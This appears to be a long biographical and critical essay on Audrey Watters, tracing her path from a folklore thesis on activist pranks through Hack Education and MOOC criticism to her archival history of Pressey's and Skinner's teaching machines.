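# Audrey Watters: Her Career from Folklore Scholar to Critic of Education Technology and AI

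## Folklore, Comparative Literature and a First Encounter with Education Technology, 1996–2010

Audrey Watters is an American writer on the history and politics of education technology, or ed-tech, which includes the devices, software and services that schools, universities and learners buy or use, and the industry that makes them. She is known mainly for the blog Hack Education, the book *Teaching Machines* (2021) and the newsletter Second Breakfast. Since 2010 she has argued that the industry's promises are much older than its salespeople admit. People inside the field also read her. John O'Brien, the head of EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, called her book "an antidote to hype" when he interviewed her for the EDUCAUSE podcast episode *Audrey Watters on the History of Personalized Learning*.

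Watters's CV lists a bachelor's degree in social sciences from the University of Wyoming (1996), an MA in folklore from the University of Oregon (2000) and doctoral study in comparative literature, also at Oregon, from 2001 to 2007. She never finished the doctorate. She writes in *Curriculum Vitae* that she was two chapters into the dissertation when she decided to leave academia.

By then Watters had taught for almost ten years, according to *Disclosures*, a public statement of her background and interests that she last updated in 2020. Her CV lists teaching fellowships from autumn 1999 to summer 2007, with a gap. Much of the work was first-year composition, but she also taught courses called "Clowns and Tricksters", "Manifesto as Political Theater" and "Feminist Science Fiction: Monsters, Cyborgs, and Women".

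### Political pranks

In December 2000 Watters, who then signed her work Audrey L. Vanderford, submitted the thesis for her folklore degree, *Political Pranks*, a study of radical activists who play practical jokes on powerful people. Vanderford (2000) followed the folklorist Richard Bauman in defining a prank as playful deceit in which one side arranges a situation so that the other misreads it and ends up embarrassed or confused. Lobbying, letter-writing and reasoned argument are usually considered the rational ways to object to something. She argued that when activists turn up with pies and costumes, their refusal to protest in those ways is already a criticism, because the performance turns a hierarchy upside down in public, even if only briefly.

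Much of the theory came from the Situationist International, a small group of mostly European artists and writers active from 1957 to 1972. They held that modern life had become a "spectacle", a flow of images for people to watch and buy. Their remedy was *détournement*, stealing an image from the spectacle and reworking it against its original purpose. They also feared that the press and advertisers would absorb any protest and sell it back as style. Vanderford took this fear seriously, and reproduced a Calvin Klein advertisement from the same issue of *SPIN* magazine that ran an article on the anarchists she was studying. But she argued that pranks are harder to absorb than slogans because they have to surprise people and so must keep changing.

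Her cases run from the 1960s to the year she was writing. The Yippies, an American protest group, threw dollar bills onto the floor of the New York Stock Exchange and briefly stopped trading while brokers scrambled for the money. In 1981 Earth First!, a radical environmental movement, unrolled 300 feet of black plastic down the face of Glen Canyon Dam, and newspapers printed photographs in which the dam looked cracked. For these two groups she relied mostly on published memoirs, interviews and earlier scholarship.

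Watters's chapter on pie-throwing draws on more recent material, the communiqués that the Biotic Baking Brigade and allied groups posted to an anarchist mailing list. She tabulated nearly forty people whom activists had targeted with pies between August 1997 and August 2000, and read the messages as closely as a literary critic would. The choice of filling, for instance, could make a political point. Activists used organic tofu cream for the head of Monsanto, which produced genetically engineered soybeans. Three activists who pied the mayor of San Francisco received six months in prison.

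She knew the last case firsthand. After the protests against the World Trade Organization (WTO) in Seattle in late 1999, the national press made the anarchists of Eugene, Oregon, notorious for smashing windows. That December two of them, known as Rotten Johnny and Kooky Dow, held a press conference at City Hall to endorse the conservative mayor, Jim Torrey, for re-election, saying he had done so much to turn Eugene into a hotbed of anarchy. When Torrey met the group in January and would not speak, they asked him to blink once for yes and twice for no, and got his approval that way to hold the next WTO meeting in Eugene. Torrey won 71 percent of the primary vote. The anarchists announced that he had expected only 60 percent and credited their own hard work for the other 11 points.

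Vanderford thought this campaign had outmaneuvered the press. In her view, reporters could not fit a clown into their usual story about violent anarchists, so they printed the jokes more or less as the anarchists delivered them. Her evidence is thin. The two pranksters told her they were pleased with the coverage, and she had followed it herself, but she did not systematically compare the reporting before and after the campaign began.

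She was more guarded about whether pranks change anything. She accepted that no method could settle the question, because spectators judge a performance by their own experience and sense of humor, and usually see it only after the media have filtered it. She did suggest that felony charges are one sign of an effect, because if officials respond to a pie with such charges, pies must threaten them in some way. That inference is weak, because prosecutors also charge many assaults that don't threaten anyone's power.

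### What the fieldwork could establish

Pranksters do not announce their pranks in advance, so Vanderford could not plan to watch them as an ethnographer might plan to watch a wedding or a festival. Instead, she studied the stories activists told afterward and the flyers, stickers and emails in which they explained what they had done. Her interviews were informal conversations with no fixed list of questions.

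In a methodological appendix to her thesis, Watters describes hearing the story of the meeting with the mayor in January 2000, laughing until she cried, and realizing she had no tape recorder. She later decided not to record at all. Her informants feared police infiltration, so she kept most of what they told her in memory, wrote down no real names and used their "action names" in the text. She also did not pursue several local pranks that nobody had publicly claimed, including the replacement of a US flag with a smiley-face one, because she did not want to collect confessions. Readers can trace the thesis's many quotations from flyers, newspapers and a public workshop, but they cannot check the private conversations.

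Watters is just as open about her loyalties in the appendix. She had been at the Seattle protests, counted many of the Eugene activists as friends, and called herself "a fan, ever more so than a critic or theorist". As a safeguard, she used what the folklorist Elaine Lawless calls reciprocal ethnography, in which the researcher shows informants her interpretations, and eventually parts of the draft, and hears their response. This is a good way to check whether she had understood what the pranksters meant, but it can't show whether they were right about the effect of their jokes. Friends who read a draft may also soften it.

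Watters had planned a feminist analysis, but her main informants were men. She regretted not trying harder to find female informants, since several of the pie-throwers were women.

Within those limits, the thesis is reliable on how a small group of activists explained themselves to one another and to the public, but much less reliable on how the mayor, the police or an ordinary Eugene voter reacted to the joke. Her subjects evidently found it fair, since she lists on her CV an essay, "The Theory of Pie", in the Biotic Baking Brigade's 2004 cookbook.

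### From pranksters' stories to the industry's

Parts of this training seem to have stayed with her. Watters rarely makes the connection herself, so it is mostly an interpretation, but some passages are similar enough to compare. In 2000 she wrote that the retelling of a prank can matter as much as the prank, and that narratives are "social acts that can be either subversive or hegemonic". "Hegemonic", a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, here describes stories that help win people's consent to the existing order. On this view, a story is evidence about the people who tell it, whether or not it is true.

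In August 2026 Watters was still collecting variants of stories, as a folklorist does. In *A Technology of Unlearning*, Watters (2026) examined a saying about the need to learn, unlearn and relearn, which appears in slide decks and books about the future of education and is often falsely attributed to the futurist Alvin Toffler. She compared it with what Toffler did write. A week later, in *Come Up to the Lab and See What's on the Slab* (2026), she gathered examples of ed-tech's defenders warning against throwing the baby out with the bathwater. Such repetition shows that a saying suits the people who use it, but not that it is false, and the misattribution does not settle whether schools should teach students how to learn.

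Watters also repeatedly asks whom a story serves. In *Present Company Excepted*, Watters (2026) treats the claim that "generative AI is here to stay" as speculation that is useful to people who want to dictate the future, and points to school districts that have already imposed moratoriums and bans. Years earlier, she had asked a similar question about "disruptive innovation", Clayton Christensen's business theory that low-cost newcomers overturn established institutions. In an OpenEd conference talk that Stephen Downes quoted with approval on his education website, she read the theory as a tale of the end times, told by people who count themselves among the chosen, and asked why anyone would look for salvation in markets rather than in communities.

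She listens to founders in the same way. Sebastian Thrun was a founder of Udacity, a company that offered massive open online courses, or MOOCs. These are university-style courses that unlimited numbers of people can take online, and their backers promoted them widely from 2012. Thrun traced his interest in education to a talk by Sal Khan about personalized learning, which is teaching that adjusts its pace or content to each student, usually by means of a machine or software. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who built machines in the 1950s to drill pupils, liked to tell how he got the idea while visiting his daughter's classroom. Watters told EDUCAUSE that she heard the same kind of tale in both men's stories, a short, compelling one that seems to solve a complicated problem in ten minutes. She added that Thrun had a financial stake in the outcome, as Thomas Edison did when he predicted that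 film would take over teaching.

Watters has made a few connections between her folklore studies and her later work explicit. When O'Brien asked how literally she took her nickname, "Ed-tech's Cassandra", she mentioned her folklore degree and said that Cassandra's story ends badly. In *Disclosures*, Watters writes that she distrusts appeals to objectivity and lists her background so that readers can place her, much as the thesis appendix did twenty years earlier. She also mentions the pie-throwing chapter there, and in the next sentence rules out ever taking Bill Gates's money. The title of a 2014 talk, "Beneath the Cobblestones, a Domain of One's Own", reworks a slogan from Paris in 1968 that she had quoted in the thesis.

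In 2000, however, the storytellers were her friends, and she used their accounts to correct the newspapers. The storytellers in her later work are mostly founders, investors and consultants, and she is suspicious of their accounts from the start.

### Blackboard, Bill Gates and a job in ed-tech

Watters first encountered ed-tech at Oregon, before she had any plan to write about it. From 1997 to 1999 she worked in the university's conference office, which ran events for educators, including a national conference on computing in education. In 1997 it met in Seattle with Bill Gates as the keynote speaker. More than twenty years later, she recalled for EDUCAUSE that the conference usually drew a couple of thousand people, but that 7,000 or 8,000 came that year. She remembered a sudden feeling that everyone had to get on board, although inventive teachers had been using computers for decades.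 In February 1998 Belgian activists hit Gates with cream pies in Brussels, and she used the incident as a case in her thesis.

The university then adopted Blackboard, a learning management system, and ordered instructors to start putting all their course material into it. Schools and universities use such software to distribute course material, collect work and record grades. Watters places this in the late 1990s and ties it to her first experience of teaching, which by her CV began in autumn 1999. She objected to the compulsion more than to the computer. In the same interview she praised Desmos, a free online graphing calculator, and Domain of One's Own, a project begun at the University of Mary Washington that gives students their own web addresses. She called the learning management system "my old nemesis".

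Watters still resents these systems. In *The Blackboard Way of Knowledge*, a talk at Princeton on 2 November 2026, Watters (2026) recalled that professors and students loathed systems like Blackboard when she was a graduate student. She does not believe the software has improved since, yet when Canvas, a rival to Blackboard, suffered outages, people complained that they could not "do school" without it. She argues that universities have bent their bureaucracy and teaching to fit these systems, and that this laid the groundwork for AI in education. The complaints about the outages are decent evidence that people depend on the software, but weaker evidence that this dependence prepared the way for AI. Her claim that the systems were widely loathed is a recollection, unsupported by a survey.

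After the doctorate, Watters joined the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE) in spring 2008 as a program manager responsible for its special interest groups. ISTE is a nonprofit association for educators who use technology. She resigned in spring 2010, after not quite two years, to become a freelance writer, and started Hack Education the same season.

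## Reporting for Technology Sites and Hack Education, 2010–2019

### Writing up startups

After ISTE, Watters wrote mostly for technology and education sites. She lists work for ReadWriteWeb, a technology news site, from spring 2010 to summer 2011, and for MindShift, the education blog of the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, from spring 2011 to winter 2012. During this period she also wrote for O'Reilly Radar, a technology publisher's site, until summer 2012, and for the trade publication Inside Higher Ed until spring 2013.

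Much of Watters's early work was ordinary business news. In *As interest in online learning grows, Udemy lands $1 million*, she named the investors in Udemy, a website where teachers could create their own online courses. She repeated the company's aim to "democratize online learning" and said some of the money would pay for engineers. In September 2010 she argued on ReadWriteWeb that startups should take part in the open-source community, and in her own news roundup Watters (2010) called LearnBoost, which had launched just over a month earlier, "pretty exemplary" in that respect. A month before, in a post on what makes an ed-tech startup revolutionary, Watters (2010) was "eager to see" which companies would become the top ones.

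At the end of the decade, her tone was very different. In *The 100 Worst Ed-Tech Debacles of the Decade*, Watters (2019) ranked all of venture capital third. In a two-sentence entry, she wrote that investors had put billions of dollars into ed-tech and pointed to the list as the result.

The change had begun by July 2011, when she was reporting on educators' doubts about Khan Academy, the library of free teaching videos. By October she was criticizing Codecademy, a site that teaches programming. Watters (2013) reported that both posts were still among her ten most-read that year. In September 2011, Watters (2011) wrote in *When Ed-Tech Startups Fail* about a classroom data tool whose users had just learned it was shutting down. She kept publishing an annual list of the best new startups, but in *Top 10 Ed-Tech Startups of 2012*, Watters (2012) admitted that she could "just as easily" have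 skipped it that year.

In March 2013, Watters (2013) looked up about 40 startups, products and initiatives that she had covered at ReadWriteWeb. She expected many of the 25 startups to have disappeared, but 24 were still in business and Amazon had bought the other. Not all the survivors were healthy, since four had changed their business and six founders or chief executives had stepped down or left. She also wondered whether she had just chosen good ones to write about. Two or three years is a short test for a company funded by investors, but the exercise is still valuable because it began with everything she had covered, unlike her list of debacles, which began with the failures.

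### Hack Education and how it paid its way

Watters opened Hack Education on 5 June 2010 with a short post. Watters (2010) wrote that technology journalists paid too little attention to ed-tech and rarely took account of the practical experience of teachers and students when they covered it. She wanted technology to disrupt some traditional ways of teaching and educators to have a larger say in designing it. She recalled in 2013 that ReadWriteWeb had discouraged her from covering the subject, so she wrote about it on the blog.

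She gave another reason in 2021, after years of historical research. She told EDUCAUSE that around 2010 she could see renewed fervor for ed-tech among a Silicon Valley crowd with "amnesia" about the dot-com boom a decade before, when they had gone through the same thing. The first post mentions neither investors nor the dot-com years, and it is more hopeful than the later account would suggest.

Watters published weekly news roundups and longer essays on the site. From 2011 to 2013 she also discussed the news on a podcast with Steve Hargadon, who ran several interview series on education; Hargadon counts 55 shows. Every December she wrote a long series on the year's trends. The first was fairly gentle. Watters (2010) thought that art and music apps had shown "great potential" for the iPad. She also posted the full text of her talks. In a fellowship application, Watters said that she licensed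 all her work openly and kept it on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. Over ten years, her work gave her and anyone else a dated record of what companies had promised.

Watters took no advertising or corporate sponsorship, and no money from the Gates or Pearson foundations. In September 2012 she said that she asked readers for donations instead, and that the business model could wait (Watters, 2012). By 2020, according to Watters, speaking had become her main income. She also refused consulting work and owned no stock in high-tech or education companies.

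She most valued the freedom this arrangement gave her to say what she wanted. She had just come back from Disrupt, a startup conference run by the technology site TechCrunch, where she saw moderators handle speakers gently and bloggers write up the sessions without context or criticism. "It's not journalism," she wrote. "It's marketing." On her own site, she could ask how a product changed who held power in a school, while trade reporters asked how much money its makers had raised.

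Watters lists more than twenty talks and panels for 2014 alone, and she found it exhausting to try to write a new one for each event. Without a university post, she also kept running into paywalls when she looked for research. Speaking fees also tie a critic to the people who invite speakers. In 2013 she gave a joint talk at InstructureCon, the conference of the company that makes the learning management system Canvas, and from 2012 to 2014 she sat on the advisory board of SXSWedu, a large education conference where companies launch products. Nothing suggests that these ties softened her criticism, and she continued to attack learning management systems. But her policy protected her from the influence of advertisers and funders more than from that of the ed-tech world in general, which supplied much of her audience.

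### A future with only ten universities

The MOOC boom produced a prediction specific enough for Watters to check. Thrun told *Wired* in 2012 that in ten years job applicants would tout their Udacity degrees. He also said that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education, and that Udacity had a shot at being one of them. Early the next year, The American Interest (2013) published a similar forecast. It predicted that half of the roughly 4,500 colleges and universities in the United States would close within fifty years, and that Harvard would enroll ten million students within ten.

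In October 2013 Watters answered Thrun in a ten-minute talk at the University of Mary Washington, *A Future With Only 10 Universities* (Watters, 2013). She took his number literally and asked how the world would get there from an estimated 17,000 institutions. She picked the ten survivors, including Oxford, Harvard, Brigham Young, the University of Google and the University of Walmart. She said someone would have to take over medical research from Johns Hopkins and economics from Chicago. Employers would dictate the courses, and private companies would run tutoring, student housing, mental health services and football.

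The joke makes the serious argument that ten institutions can be enough only if a university does nothing but deliver content. Each item on her list is something else that universities do. "I think he's utterly wrong," she concluded. When she asked what could stand in the way, she named community, local expertise, open networks and human connection, "but mostly resistance".

At the start of 2013, Thrun announced with California's governor and the president of San Jose State University that the university would give credit for special versions of Udacity courses. A few months later the university paused the project over the quality of the courses. That fall Thrun told *Fast Company*, "We have a lousy product." In her 2019 list, Watters noted that very few students finished a MOOC and that most of those who did well already had degrees. By then Coursera had raised more than $310 million and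 Udacity about $160 million, but both still needed revenue, and most of the free courses and free certificates were gone. TechCrunch had written that the San Jose pilot would "end college as we know it", but its later article *Why Is The University Still Here?* described the course model Coursera favored as unsuccessful on the surface.

The fifty-year forecast can't be judged until 2062, but by 2019 Udacity was nowhere near replacing universities, and Watters had been right to doubt that it would. Her explanation was less accurate. In 2013 she expected resistance to stop the MOOCs, but her own later history describes weak courses, low completion and a search for income, and contains little about resistance. Online teaching also did not fail along with MOOCs. The 2019 list has a separate entry on universities that hired outside companies to run their online programs, a business that several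 MOOC providers then tried to enter.

### Monsters, domains and a graphing calculator

Watters collected her talks in four self-published books, starting with *The Monsters of Education Technology* in 2014. She published a sequel in each of the next three years, beginning with *The Revenge of the Monsters of Education Technology*. Her point was that people make the machines the title seems to condemn, and could make them differently. She ended a 2016 talk on this theme by saying that education technology "is our creation. It need not be our monster." Downes enjoyed the talk and quoted that ending.

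Watters described what better education technology would look like in an interview about the first collection. Herold (2015), in *Confronting Ed Tech's 'Monsters'*, asked about her complaint that ed-tech had so much Skinner and so little Seymour Papert or Alan Kay. Skinner's school of psychology, behaviorism, explains learning by the reinforcement of observable behavior. Watters saw it in ClassDojo, an app teachers use to reward and correct pupils' conduct on the spot. Papert and Kay, two pioneers of computing for children, wanted children to use computers to explore and build things. She gave two examples of that tradition: the maker movement, in which students use mathematics because they need it for something they are making, and the building game Minecraft.

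Herold also challenged her for writing that Khan Academy "sucks" when many teachers, parents and students liked it. She conceded that it had "some really great things" about it, but objected to the hype and to the idea that videos and exercises could work for most people without classmates, mentors or meaningful work. This position is more moderate than the line from the book and easier to defend.

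*Claim Your Domain* (2015) sets out Watters's main positive proposal, that students should control their own digital identities and work. In practice this meant projects like Domain of One's Own. Watters told EDUCAUSE that she wished more universities would support it, because a student with a website can publish as a scholar in training. She contrasted this with the surveillance software that universities used during the pandemic to catch cheats in online exams, which treats students as potential fraudsters. She offered her own career as an example, since she had built it by posting her scholarship on her own site. Hers is only one case, and it is unusual because she already had years of graduate training. In her 2019 list she quoted the sociologist Tressie McMillan Cottom's criticism of online education designed for "roaming autodidacts", self-motivated learners whom designers tend to imagine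 as white, educated and male. The same worry applies to Watters's favorite project unless teachers give students a good deal of help, because a personal website best suits a confident writer.

Her other regular example was Desmos, a free online graphing calculator whose sale in 2022 prompted her to close Hack Education. High schools have long required students to buy graphing calculators that cost about a hundred dollars, often from Texas Instruments. Watters traced this requirement to standardized tests and business relationships, and thought Desmos exposed it. She also liked that its founder loved mathematics and that students used it to draw cartoons with formulas. When O'Brien asked which technology had got things right, she named these two and said she wished there were more.

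### Men explaining technology

Watters's case for student-owned websites came partly from her experience with her own. In November 2014, again at Mary Washington, she gave a talk called "Men Explain Technology to Me", after Rebecca Solnit's essay about men who lecture women on subjects the women know better. Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in gaming, was then at its height. Watters (2014) said that people had sent her death and rape threats over her writing on education technology. She had removed comments from her blog, but the abuse continued by email and on social media, and the companies rarely acted on her complaints. More often, men she did not know explained MOOCs, learning management systems and the history of ed-tech to her on Twitter, where more than 26,000 people followed her for her expertise in these subjects.

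She also cited evidence beyond her own experience. In a survey by the Pew Research Internet Project, 44 percent of men and 37 percent of women reported at least one kind of online harassment. Watters argued that the harassment of women differed in degree and purpose, noting that about a quarter of women aged 18 to 24 reported having been stalked online. She also cited a University of Maryland experiment in which researchers put fake accounts into chat rooms. Accounts with feminine names received an average of 100 sexually explicit or threatening messages a day, while those with masculine names received 3.7. The experiment is her best evidence that gender itself attracts abuse, because no one in the chat rooms could have been reacting to a blogger's opinions.

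The second half of her argument was that if men build most software, their assumptions will become part of its design. *Men (Still) Explain Technology to Me*, her version for a British audience the next year, gave examples. Forms offer two genders in a drop-down menu, or ask for a first and last name in an order that does not fit Chinese names. Discussion forums let users vote comments up, so the most active few decide which questions everyone sees. On Reddit, the model for that feature, roughly 84 percent of users were male. Watters used the anthropologist Amber Case's phrase "templated self" for the identity that such software allows a person to have.

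Watters cited figures showing that men held 83 percent of technical jobs at Google and 90 percent at Twitter, but those are general technology companies. She asked what the percentages were for ed-tech firms and MOOC forums but had no answer. The forms and forums she described are real, and their design could plausibly reflect who built them, but she did not compare products made by different kinds of teams.

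Watters rejected the usual advice that women should hide behind pseudonyms or stay inside the learning management system, where she had also seen people behave horribly. She wanted remedies that were both technical and social. One was the BlockBot, a tool from feminist developers that let Twitter users block a shared list of known harassers. Another was a rule that students who own their websites don't have to host anyone else's comments, and critics can reply on their own sites.

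### "Ed-tech's Cassandra" and the charge of negativity

By the middle of the decade, Watters was receiving recognition from within the field she criticized. In 2014 she received a small grant from the Shuttleworth Foundation. Richardson (2014), in *Announcing*, introduced her as editorial director of a new membership site for school leaders and called her one of the best education bloggers he knew. *The Chronicle of Higher Education* named her one of its "Tech Innovators" for 2015, and she received a Spencer fellowship in education journalism in 2017. On Academe Blog, Reichman (2020), in *Audrey Watters' Ed-Tech Disasters of the Decade*, called Hack Education a must-read for anyone who cares about teaching.

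It is unclear who first called Watters "ed-tech's Cassandra", after the woman in Greek myth who foretold the fall of Troy and was not believed. Watters puts the nickname in quotation marks in her biography, as though someone else had said it first. O'Brien remembered her calling herself that on her website, and she agreed that she had, but a moment later she said she "didn't choose the name". She used it to answer a reviewer, Michael Horn, who had described her as snarky, replying that Cassandra wasn't snarky but was begging people to think. The reply is a little unfair to Horn, since Watters says on Hack Education's front page that she wanted a publication that was "smart and snarky". The comparison also flatters her, because Cassandra was never wrong and Watters had been wrong about those 25 startups.

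Friends, as well as people in the industry, complained that Watters was too negative. In January 2015 Downes, who had often praised her, noticed "a certain cynicism" in her annual review of trends. He thought it unavoidable in anyone who covers the field for long enough, and added that he also built things. Watters objected that people describe women's work as emotion or chatter and men's work as building. "I'm building criticism," she wrote, along with a history of what ed-tech had forgotten and data on its funding. Downes said he hadn't meant that. He thought he saw the subject differently because he had built online courses and two learning management systems and she had not. Both had a point, since making software teaches things that reporting does not, but a critic can judge a product without having built one.

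The 2019 list revived the argument. Watters had written at the top that successes were "not my job", and readers complained that she had not also listed the 100 best achievements. She answered in her newsletter, which Downes quoted, that ed-tech "does not need my validation" and added, "It needs criticism." She denied that good and bad ed-tech existed in equal measure, and asked what would follow if the whole business were inseparable from privatization, behavioral engineering and surveillance. That question is hard to reconcile with her praise for Desmos and Domain of One's Own. Downes thought there was some good in ed-tech but agreed that she had no duty to balance it against the bad. A columnist at Inside Higher Ed, the chief academic officer of a college, attributed many of the hundred cases to the failures of people trying to make money from education. He thought the same technology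 could serve students well, as free, openly licensed textbooks do.

Downes later criticized her more sharply, saying that she never got to know "lower-case edtech", the people who work for open access and care about learners, and so could not recognize that many had listened to her. This underrates the attention she paid to Domain of One's Own and her talks at open-education conferences, although her list of a hundred disasters does include little about such work.

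The list is strongest on money, promises and failures, which leave public evidence that readers can check. Parents protested against InBloom, a store of student data with more than 400 possible fields, and New York restricted such contracts by law. InBloom closed little more than a year after its launch, having spent $100 million in funding. AltSchool raised almost $180 million for a chain of technology-heavy private schools, then gave up the schools to sell software. Los Angeles planned to spend $1.3 billion on giving every student an iPad, then canceled its contract with Apple amid questions about the bidding. Together, these cases show how often buyers accepted large claims without much proof.

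A collection of failures like Watters's cannot show how much an average student gained or lost from ed-tech, because it leaves out the ordinary products that worked passably and doesn't compare students with similar ones who went without. One paper that Downes quoted found that even the most widely used innovations had "mixed and inconsistent outcomes", though they were "not worthless". Watters had to rely on other people's research about learning, and she used it unevenly. When the College Board reported that 20 hours of practice on Khan Academy was associated with an average gain of 115 points on the SAT, the college admissions test, she rightly relayed the caution that the students who practiced most may have been the most motivated. But when the president of edX, the MOOC provider founded by Harvard and MIT, claimed that students learn a great deal from instant feedback, she replied in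 parentheses, "There is not", without citing a study.

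## The Spencer Fellowship and the Archival History Teaching Machines

### Looking for ed-tech's "PayPal Mafia"

In January 2017 Watters applied for a fellowship to find out who was funding the companies she had spent years covering. The Spencer Education Journalism Fellowship brings reporters to Columbia Journalism School for an academic year. Spencer Fellows' *About the Fellowship* describes four fellows who each work on one long project with advice from scholars at Columbia and Teachers College. According to Columbia Journalism School (2026), the fellowship started 19 years ago with support from the Spencer Foundation. The Spencer Foundation's *Spencer Education Journalism Fellowship* states that each fellow now receives an $85,000 living stipend and $7,500 for research.

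Watters posted a draft of her proposal on a new section of her site, Hack Education (2017). She asked whether ed-tech had an equivalent of what reporters call the "PayPal Mafia", the founders and early employees of PayPal who went on to start or fund much of Silicon Valley. Its members might perhaps have passed through Pearson, Kaplan, Teach for America or the Gates Foundation, and she asked whether such a network could explain how an idea spreads. Her main example was personalization. Knewton, whose founder had worked at Kaplan, and AltSchool, whose founder came from Google, both sold software that recommended what a student should study next. Peter Thiel had invested in both companies. She wanted education reporters to examine ed-tech's funding, as well as the stories that make a product seem necessary in a classroom.

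Watters (2017) widened the plan when she won the award that March. Betsy DeVos, the new secretary of education, had filed a 108-page financial disclosure, which reminded Watters that private equity and hedge fund investors also mattered in education, though they boasted less than venture capitalists.

The project depended on a database in which Watters had begun to link investors, founders and executives to companies, initiatives and buzzwords. She promised to publish the data openly, but admitted on Hack Education's *The Education Technology Industry Network* that there was "not much there yet". In October 2018, after her year at Columbia, Spencer Fellows' *Audrey Watters* (2018) still described the public version as forthcoming. She seems not to have finished it before she stopped updating Hack Education in 2022.

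Some raw files remain online. One Hack Education file lists the size, round and investors of deals in 2017, such as the $5.2 million that Owl Ventures and three other funds put into Lingo Live, a language-learning startup. Another lists the Gates Foundation's education grants for 2016. The files show who funded what, but they leave out the careers and political ties Watters had meant to trace, so they cannot be used to settle whether ed-tech has a mafia. Even with a complete database, it would have been hard to show that investors spread an idea. Thiel, for example, may have backed two personalization companies only because he expected the idea to sell.

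Watters published an essay from the project, "The Fables of School Reform", in *The Baffler*, but the larger result of the year was a proposal for a different book.

### From a weekend in Palo Alto to the archives

Watters told EDUCAUSE that a weekend in late 2012 helped inspire *Teaching Machines*. Thrun, who predicted a world with ten universities that year, had invited her and several others to Palo Alto to talk about the future of education. In her retelling, he said that people had suddenly gained the ability to personalize education and that nobody had thought of it before. She also remembered him saying that self-driving cars would make roads 90 percent more efficient. She had no idea how he got the number, but thought he saw schools the same way, as a large engineering project with dials to turn.

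In September 2014 Watters gave a talk at Harvard on the history of teaching machines, and in February 2015 she published an essay on Hack Education (2015) about one from the 1920s. Her book on the subject took shape in the second half of her Spencer Fellowship year. In May 2018 Watters (2018) sent an agent a proposal and a sample chapter, and wrote that she hoped to move from "blogger" to "book author".

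Watters spent three days in March 2018 with the papers of the psychologist Sidney Pressey at Ohio State University, and later five days with B. F. Skinner's at Harvard. In November she went to the Educational Testing Service in Princeton, which holds the papers of Ben Wood, a Columbia professor who advised IBM. In her research diary, Watters (2018) explained that she wanted to learn about the difficulties of designing, making and selling teaching machines, because inventors come across differently in their letters than in their published articles.

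Watters noted on *Teaching Machines*, the website where she kept the diary, that she had 30 hours at Harvard to go through more than 27 cubic feet of paper. On the last day she had "barely scratched the surface", with about 23 boxes of correspondence left, and she planned a short return visit. A trip to Stanford for the papers of Patrick Suppes, another figure in the book, did not work out as planned. Watters (2018) also could not find any papers of Norman Crowder, who invented a rival machine called the AutoTutor. The private record is therefore richest for two professors who deposited their letters in university libraries but failed in business, and thinner for the people who did better.

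### Pressey's Automatic Teacher

The teaching machines in the book are mostly mechanical devices, built between the 1920s and the 1960s, that gave students questions and responded immediately to each answer. Historians often credit Pressey with the first, which he developed in 1924. He was already selling standardized tests. As Watters recounts in her essay, which boundary 2 also published, he and a collaborator had more than a dozen on the market by the middle of the decade and sold a couple of hundred thousand copies a year, all of which had to be marked.

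Pressey built a device about the size of a portable typewriter, which he called the Automatic Teacher. It presented multiple-choice questions and recorded the student's answers. When the operator switched a lever, the machine would not advance until the student answered correctly, which turned it from a testing device into a teaching one. One of his machines gave out candy for a right answer. He argued that automation would relieve the teacher of grading and drill and free her for "real teaching of the inspirational".

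Pressey then tried to find a manufacturer. Watters (2018) found in his letters that most companies could not imagine a market for his machine. W. M. Welch, a maker of scientific equipment, finally agreed to make it, but Pressey struggled to get it built as he wanted and then to sell it to schools. Welch dropped the machine in 1937, having sold fewer than 200.

The Depression was another obstacle to teaching machines. Watters told The MIT Press Reader in *Can the Classroom Ever Be Automated?* that people had rightly chosen to put money into people instead of machines. Four typewriter companies had refused to make Pressey's machine, but Watters (2018) discovered in Wood's papers that the same four were paying handsomely for a study he ran of typewriters in education. They evidently saw money in schools, at least for typewriters. She could not have learned this from Pressey's own letters, which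 is a good argument for visiting more than one archive.

### Skinner visits a fourth-grade class

Skinner came to the idea from his behaviorist research on reinforcement. Ivan Pavlov had conditioned an involuntary response in dogs, salivating at the sound of a bell, while Skinner worked on voluntary behavior. In what he called operant conditioning, the experimenter waits for an animal to do something, then rewards the action so that the animal does it more often. He had taught pigeons to play ping-pong this way. During the Second World War he trained pigeons to steer missiles, though the military never used the birds.

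In the fall of 1953 Skinner watched his daughter's math class at Shady Hill, a private school in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *The Engineered Student*, an excerpt from the book, Watters writes that it bothered him that the children would not learn until the next day whether their answers were right, and that they all had to work at the same pace, so that some squirmed with boredom and others with frustration. Within a few days he had built a wooden box. The child put in a card with an arithmetic problem and moved two levers to compose the answer. If it was right, a light appeared in a hole in the card. On a later model the child set the answer and tried to turn a knob, which moved and rang a bell only if the answer was correct.

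B. F. Skinner presented his teaching machine at the University of Pittsburgh in March 1954. He estimated that teaching a child arithmetic properly required about 25,000 reinforcements, far more than one teacher could give each child in a class, though he later called this figure a guess. He said the teacher was out of date as a "mere reinforcing mechanism". A professor of education in the audience muttered to a colleague that Skinner was kidding.

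Newspapers that summer credited Skinner with inventing the teaching machine. When Edwin Boring, a historian of psychology, repeated this in a journal he edited, one of Pressey's colleagues wrote to Boring in January 1958 to protest. Boring took Skinner to lunch and ran a short correction in June, which said that Pressey's machine let students learn from their errors while Skinner's aimed to eliminate them. The printed correction sounded confident, but Boring admitted in a private letter that he did not "fully understand the difference". Skinner himself acknowledged Pressey as his predecessor in an article in *Science* that October.

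Pressey had been writing to Skinner since 1954, warmly at first, but then he sent a warning. His own students had learned very quickly from the machine, but when he tested them on some of the same material a week later, in a slightly different context, "very little appeared left". They seemed to remember almost nothing if he rephrased the questions. He had found the devices worthwhile only as part of a whole system of instruction, and he urged Skinner to keep experimenting before anyone manufactured anything.

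### Water heaters and a machine called Didak

Unlike Pressey, Skinner had fame, a Harvard professorship and an introduction to a member of IBM's board. IBM had turned Pressey down, and Watters (2018) described its dealings with Skinner as "a bad business relationship". *Those magnificent men with their teaching machines*, Mertala's (2021) review of the book, notes that when IBM gave up on the machines, it transferred the rights to the lessons to Skinner, although Susan Meyer had developed them. Watters devotes a chapter to such lessons, known as programmed instruction, because a machine is useless without a carefully ordered series of questions.

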